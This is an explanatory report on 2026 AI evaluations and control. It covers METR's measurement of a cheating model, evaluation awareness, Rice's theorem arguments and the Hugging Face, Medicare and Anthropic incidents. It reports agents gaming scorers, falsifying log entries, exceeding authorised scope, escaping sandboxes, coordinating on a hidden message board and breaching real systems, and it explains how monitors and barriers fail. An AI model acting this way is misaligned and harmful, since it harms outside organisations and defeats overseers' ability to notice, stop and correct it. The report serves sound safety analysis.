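AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how large the effect can be. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, compared with 42.6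 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been recorded as failures. AISI adds that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results further.

The minimum applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' standard protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result proves that these models can break into that network without help, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it as proof that they can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

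### Three time horizons for one model

A success counts towards the minimum only if the model achieved it legitimately. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had difficulty meeting this condition in June 2026.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR set Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then uses the success rate at each length to estimate the length at which success falls to 50%.

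Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon three times, scoring such attempts differently each time.

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
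|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, and long tasks are needed to narrow the estimate for a strong model.

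None of the scoring rules separates Sol's capability from its propensity to cheat. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Other tests have the same problem, since AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

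METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR had set out to make an independent measurement and instead made a forecast from earlier models and the developer's own data.

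### How much a thousand clean runs prove

Propensity tests can miss harmful behavior by chance, even when the model does nothing to confuse them. If a model has an unknown probability p of doing something harmful in any one run, the chance that testers see no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the chance that random audits all miss a team's badly understood work.

To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5 per cent of the time:

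(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a system completes a series of test runs without failing, statisticians can estimate the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs. This is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper end is 0.3 per cent. If the product then handles a million tasks, the developer cannot rule out about 3,000 failures at that level of confidence, although the true number may well be zero.

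The same formula shows how easily tests can miss a rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 100,000 runs, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1 per cent. Yet a million uses would produce about ten cases. Testers would need roughly 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. That many runs is feasible for short chatbot conversations, but would cost about 50 million dollars at 168 dollars per run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

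The rule of three also describes the best case, because real tests only partly meet its assumptions. Graders have to recognise every failure, which is hard if the model conceals it. The runs have to be independent, but a thousand runs spread over ten scenarios may reveal little more than whether the model fails in those ten. Finally, the runs have to be a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes OpenAI as saying in December 2026 that it wants models to behave well "across far more situations than we can ever test". A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI also amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

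Testers can make their sample more representative by copying real tasks more closely. That stops working if the model behaves differently when it notices that a task is a test.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that tests are a fair sample of real use, because the system can respond to a feature that only tests have. The 3/n calculation still gives a correct upper limit on the failure rate in tests, but evaluators cannot assume that this limit holds in real use.

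Researchers mostly detect a model's recognition that it is being tested by searching its chain of thought for remarks about testing, so their figures miss any recognition the model does not write down. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. A follow-up paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training aimed at capabilities. Such reasoning can therefore develop without developers doing anything special to produce it, because working out how tasks are scored can help a model learn to score well.

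In June 2026, a laboratory called Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also detect when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

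Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the most direct evidence that it does is small and informal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, a line at the start of the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent without it and 7 per cent with it. Changing only that line is a sound way to isolate a cause, but the experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and the post calls its results very tentative.

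OpenAI's own study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found the opposite effect. It compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

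The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. Some scenarios may also have been confusing, which could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure.

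So evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. This inconsistency makes forecasting harder than a constant bias would. If models always behaved 20 points better in tests, developers could subtract 20 points, but work on older models suggests that no such correction exists. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models rules that conflicted with 32 values, such as sympathy or autonomy. Telling a model that its answers might be monitored raised its compliance with the rules by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation depended on the combination of model and value.

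Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests, mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, and always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Both percentages are within the ranges that OpenAI measured. Of 1,000 clean runs, only 200 then show how the model behaves when it believes a task is real. The rule of three puts the ceiling on its failure rate in those cases at 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. Since the model takes 90 per cent of real tasks to be real, the clean record is compatible with up to 13,500 failures in a million uses, more than four times the original figure of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs set no ceiling on its failure rate when it believes a task is real.

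OpenAI says it will make its tests more realistic so that they are harder to detect. But it also reports that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, so an environment that one model takes for real may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. It is also difficult to hide where a test is taking place. AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

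METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that can detect and report crude misbehaviour would probably also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

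### Two tests that disagree about Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would go beyond the limits of an assigned security test. AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the agreed scope, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

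Both non-zero percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model did have 48 runs, GPT-5.5 could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6 per cent despite making no attacks in the test, so the test would not clearly separate it from Sol. The gap between Astra and Sol is too large to attribute to chance.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make explicit that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It had often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

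OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Anyone who had seen only one of the two tests would have expected the wrong model to behave better in the other.

Both may be accurate, because a propensity is a rate in a given kind of situation, and a model can respect limits in one kind and ignore them in another. If a developer reports a single figure for how often its model oversteps, that figure therefore depends on the test as much as on the model. The disagreement is also a reason to discount general claims that one model is better aligned than another, unless several testers using different methods agree.

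AISI says the main limitation of its result is that the model may suspect it is in a simulation. That suspicion might lead a model to do things it would otherwise avoid, or to behave better than it otherwise would, so the real rate could be lower or higher than 29.2 per cent. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. An incident during AISI's own testing gives this view some support, because another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned attack of this type.

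AISI built its test partly on lessons from earlier incidents. That works for kinds of failure that someone has already seen, but AISI says that how to find failures no previous model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

### The argument from Rice's theorem

Testing can never cover every input, but computer scientists regularly prove that a program will behave correctly on all of them. Several authors argue that mathematics rules out such proofs for AI, based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

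1. An AI system is a computer program.
2. Whether the system is safe depends on what it does, across all the inputs it could receive, and not on how its code is written.
3. Some programs are safe in this sense and others are not.
4. For any property of this kind, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has the property. This is Rice's theorem.
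5. Therefore no algorithm can determine, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe.

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, we can build a new program that runs Q and then does something unsafe if Q stops. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs for ever. A perfect safety checker could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

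The argument is valid and its premises are hard to dispute, though one might quibble that real computers, unlike Turing's theoretical machines, have finite memory. But step 5 is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only a single method that works for every program. It may still be possible to prove things about a particular program, and a developer wants to know about the particular system it is about to release.

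In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but reply that engineers can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, which yields an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction. They also note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

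Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if the output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. The system can then never return an output that fails the check, whatever the network inside it does. This guarantee can fail for agents, which call the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, but a fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee.

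The weak point of a test is the judge, the part that decides whether an output is acceptable. Nobody knows how to write a judge that checks whether an answer will harm anyone, though it is easy to write one that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1. With an agent, each action may also be acceptable by itself while the whole sequence has a bad result. OpenAI encountered this problem with a model built to work alone for long periods.

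Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment. But he argues that a truly general AI would modify itself, and that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. He also argues that supervision by a second AI would not help, because an AI capable of auditing a general AI would be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

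This extends the original argument but has the same gap. No algorithm can assess every possible modification, but a developer need not allow them all. It could accept only those that come with a proof, or freeze the system and check it again after each change. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. They are, but engineers in other dangerous industries routinely make similar ones.

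Cases that can be decided in principle are more troubling for developers, because they can still be very hard to decide in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking such a property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual problems of this kind turn out to be manageable. The paper also acknowledges that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

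Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but it still allows statistical bounds like 3/n and proofs about particular systems. There is no such proof for today's frontier models because they are enormous and nobody can state precisely what the proof should establish.

### What developers can predict

Some forecasts about frontier AI are fairly accurate, especially those about average capability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged that this fit the existing trend. Surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average, so forecasters can be roughly right about the next model's overall level without knowing which tasks it will solve.

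Forecasts of when a model will pass a particular threshold are less dependable. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, and AISI found in May 2026 that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. In both cases AISI underestimated the models, which is more dangerous for anyone planning defences than overestimating them.

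Behaviour has no comparable trend line, but tests of it can be useful. OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had observed in use, and found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely once deployed. However, it wrote these tests only after the failures had occurred. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi, the company said that limited internal use of one model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access.

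OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation during training and internal use, and with AI agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment and fabricated records without telling the user. Such findings prove that these behaviours are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because how often an auditor finds a failure depends on how hard it searches.

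## What it means to control an AI system

A developer may be able to control its AI system even if it cannot predict what the system will do. Control consists of four powers, and a developer can have some without the others.

The power to limit is the ability to keep a system's actions within a chosen set of files, accounts and networks, even if the system tries to get beyond them. The power to notice is the ability to find out that a system has done something its task did not permit, soon enough to act. This takes a signal, such as an alarm, and a person who understands it. The power to stop is the ability to end the activity, in every running copy, once somebody decides to. The power to correct is the ability to change the system or its surroundings so that the same kind of failure does not happen again.

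The developer of a coding agent that edits its own tests could lock the test files, compare them before and after each run, shut the agent down, or retrain it. If the lock works, it prevents the edits even when nobody is watching for them. If there is no lock and nobody compares the files, the developer may not notice the edits and so may never use the off switch, even if it works.

Once a system is past its limits, the time it has to do harm is

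T = t_notice + t_decide + t_stop

that is, the time until someone realises what is happening, plus the time they take to decide, plus the time the shutdown takes. An instant off switch removes only the last term. In the incidents of 2026 the first term was by far the largest.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task that required files it could not reach, because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to get round the block. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note in an internal service that supplied software to all the agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own,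 and so used the service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

OpenAI then had three chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. They also identified the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, and cyber evaluations resumed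 on 7 July.

The repair lasted less than 47 hours. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. That afternoon they started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

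On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from limited access on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production server workers and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

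Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that day. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

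Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to investigate properly and begin stopping the evaluation. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible. On 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and its derivatives. It then found another checkpoint of the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

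The agents gained nothing from any of this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained.

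Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that reasoned "This is arguably unauthorized" but still prioritised finding a solution. Some agents refused to take part, but among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90 per cent joined in.

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of which appeared to be small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. A developer that relies on logs to notice misbehaviour needs to be sure that faked entries do not reach them. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool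 human reviewers.

OpenAI's power to limit therefore failed twice. Its power to notice failed until 19 July because staff did not put the signals together, although the alarms mostly worked. Its power to stop was available on 27 June, but nobody used it. When OpenAI did use it, the evaluation stopped quickly, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

Fortune reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents had already taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

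### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, between OpenAI's first two missed warnings, another of its agents was researching Australian public spending on medicines for an internal capability evaluation. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent got past the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that it wrote files to an internal server.

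The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal.

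The response was slow. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face breach. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 30 days later, when it emailed a public mailbox for reports of security weaknesses. The agency that runs the portal told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the access public on 24 September, Australian time.

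Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described delays in Canberra too, based on emails and texts.

The limits on the agent failed at the portal, since the agent needed the internet for its task and OpenAI had no reason to cut it off. Neither side noticed what the agent was doing at the time, so nobody could stop it. Australia's main correction was to ask for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected site. Whether the United States bears any responsibility towards Australia is a question of international law.

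### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All took place in exercises that required the model to find hidden information on a simulated network. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular.

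In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's security system removed it. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to continue the attack. Mythos 5 had initially reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but later concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

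In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later determined that the company was unrelated to the exercise and stopped on its own.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic could therefore stop its systems as soon as it looked, but it didn't look until about three months after the earliest incidents. It is encouraging that the research model stopped itself, but this is evidence about the model's behaviour, not about Anthropic's control over it.

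| Power | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Failed by 26 May; failed again within 47 hours of a repair | Failed at the portal | Absent, because internet access was on by mistake |
| Notice | Warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 54 days | About three months for the earliest |
| Stop | Evaluation: about a day after the 19 July alert; last known checkpoint: 10 days | No opportunity | Same day |
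| Correct | First repair failed; broader changes followed | Data to move to a safer site | More monitoring and stricter checks on contractors |

OpenAI has since set itself time limits. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The combined hour would have been more than fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to spread through the network, but too slow for Mythos 5's package, which did its damage in about an hour. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

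OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Those monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its detection of this behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure. Such monitoring also depends on models writing down what they are doing, which GPT-6 Astra does less reliably than its predecessor.

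### Does control require understanding?

Developers cannot explain how their models produce their behaviour, and it is tempting to infer that they cannot control them either. The inference needs something like these premises:

1. To control a system is to keep its behaviour within acceptable bounds in the situations it will meet, including new ones.
2. Nobody can do that without predicting how the system will behave in new situations.
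3. Such predictions require an explanation of how the system produces its behaviour, because tests cover only the situations tested.
4. Developers have no such explanation for frontier AI systems.
5. Therefore developers cannot control frontier AI systems.

The conclusion follows, and premise 4 is close to the truth. Premises 2 and 3 are the doubtful ones.

Medicine is the standard counterexample to premise 3. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane did so in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors learned safe doses by giving the drugs to patients and recording the results. That worked because a new patient's body is usually much like those of earlier patients, but trials can replace an explanation only as far as new cases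 resemble the old ones. For example, manufacturers sold thalidomide as a safe sedative in the late 1950s without adequate tests in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

Engineers get around premise 2 by containing what they cannot predict. The designers of a nuclear reactor's containment building do not know which pipe might burst, so they calculate the greatest pressure a serious accident could produce and design a shell to withstand it. A fuse similarly cuts the current at a set level, whatever the fault. Both methods require an upper limit on what the contents can do, which engineers can calculate from physics.

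The comparison with AI first fails here, because a capability test gives only a lower limit on what a system can do. The designer of a test environment is like an engineer who knows the minimum pressure to expect but not the maximum.

The second difference is that an agent searches for weak points. Suppose a barrier has 1,000 possible weak points and one of them is open. An accident that strikes one point at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. If 1,200 agents each try one point at random, without communicating, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. If they tell each other which points they have tried, they can avoid repeats and are certain to find the opening. So a message board can be dangerous even if it makes no individual agent more capable.

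Adding more barriers, the usual advice, also helps less against a system that searches for a way through. Two independent barriers that each let through one accident in a thousand will together stop all but one in a million. But an agent that can tell when it has passed the first barrier needs at most 1,000 attempts on each, or 2,000 in total rather than a million. The second barrier is still worth having, mostly because each attempt is another chance to detect the agent. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, an agent would have about one chance in 23,000 of making 1,000 attempts undetected. OpenAI's plan calls for several independent controls that prevent, detect and limit damage. Detection matters most against a searching system, provided that somebody acts on the alarm.

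Premise 2 does not become true just because the system searches for ways round its barriers. Banks and prisons have long guarded against people who do the same, without a theory of the brain. They do know roughly how fast a person can work, and they can deter people with the threat of punishment. Neither advantage applies well to a thousand agents sharing their discoveries at machine speed. Even so, Hugging Face detected and removed such a group within days, before it knew which model was involved.

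The argument therefore does not prove that control is impossible. Limiting a system, noticing what it does and stopping it require some knowledge of its capabilities but little understanding of how it works.

The objection is much stronger when applied to the power to correct. After an incident, a developer has to find out what caused the behaviour and whether its remedy removes that cause. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks an independent investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. OpenAI has part of an answer. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. It now plans to reward models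 for stopping safely or saying that a task is broken.

That remedy is reasonable, but it is based on an explanation of the training, not of the resulting network, so the model might still learn to respect limits only when it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The drop is impressive, but OpenAI measured it in a test, so it cannot rule out that the model behaves better only when it suspects one.

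### Loss of control or poor security

The events of July look like two different stories depending on whether one starts with the agents or with the staff.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used the same phrase in a personal essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last such warning. The case for this reading is that nobody told the agents to attack anyone. They organised themselves through a channel their developer had not provided, many of them knew they were exceeding their task, and they continued for days without human direction.

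The other reading is that people were to blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the shared service and had not extended its usual safeguards to the tests. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model.

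These readings are more compatible than they seem, because the breach required both the security lapses and the agents' behaviour. Without the lapses, the agents probably would not have got out, or not for long. But an ordinary program with an accidental internet connection would not seek out a company to break into, and some agents in the same environment declined to. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI reached much the same view, treating the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

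What developers do next depends partly on whether careless staff were the whole problem, since good security practice would then solve it. The repair of 5 and 6 July suggests they were not. Responders did much of what a security team normally does after a break-in, and new agents still got through by another route in two days. However, the responders did not know that the agents had been cooperating, which was a failure of communication among people.

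The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control in the sense that, for eleven days after the agents regained internet access, nobody at OpenAI was in a position to direct or halt the attack. But OpenAI was still able to regain control, since it ended the evaluation within about a day of recognising the problem. Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary failures, because its models used internet access that had been left open and had been told that nothing they found was real. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because it carried on after working out that what it had found was real.

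### Pauses, and promises to pause

A developer gives up little when it stops one evaluation but a great deal when it stops developing its best models, and it has to impose the second limit on itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work several times in 2026. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July, then suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records this suspension as a temporary halt in AI training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays.

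A second round followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI continued the series, and AISI has tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

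Some pauses came from the US government rather than the developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June the White House banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models.

Developers had meant to settle such decisions in advance through safety frameworks, their own rules for dangerous capabilities. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

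OpenAI's framework has kept its thresholds, but the company can still release a model that crosses one. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. It began releasing Astra two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

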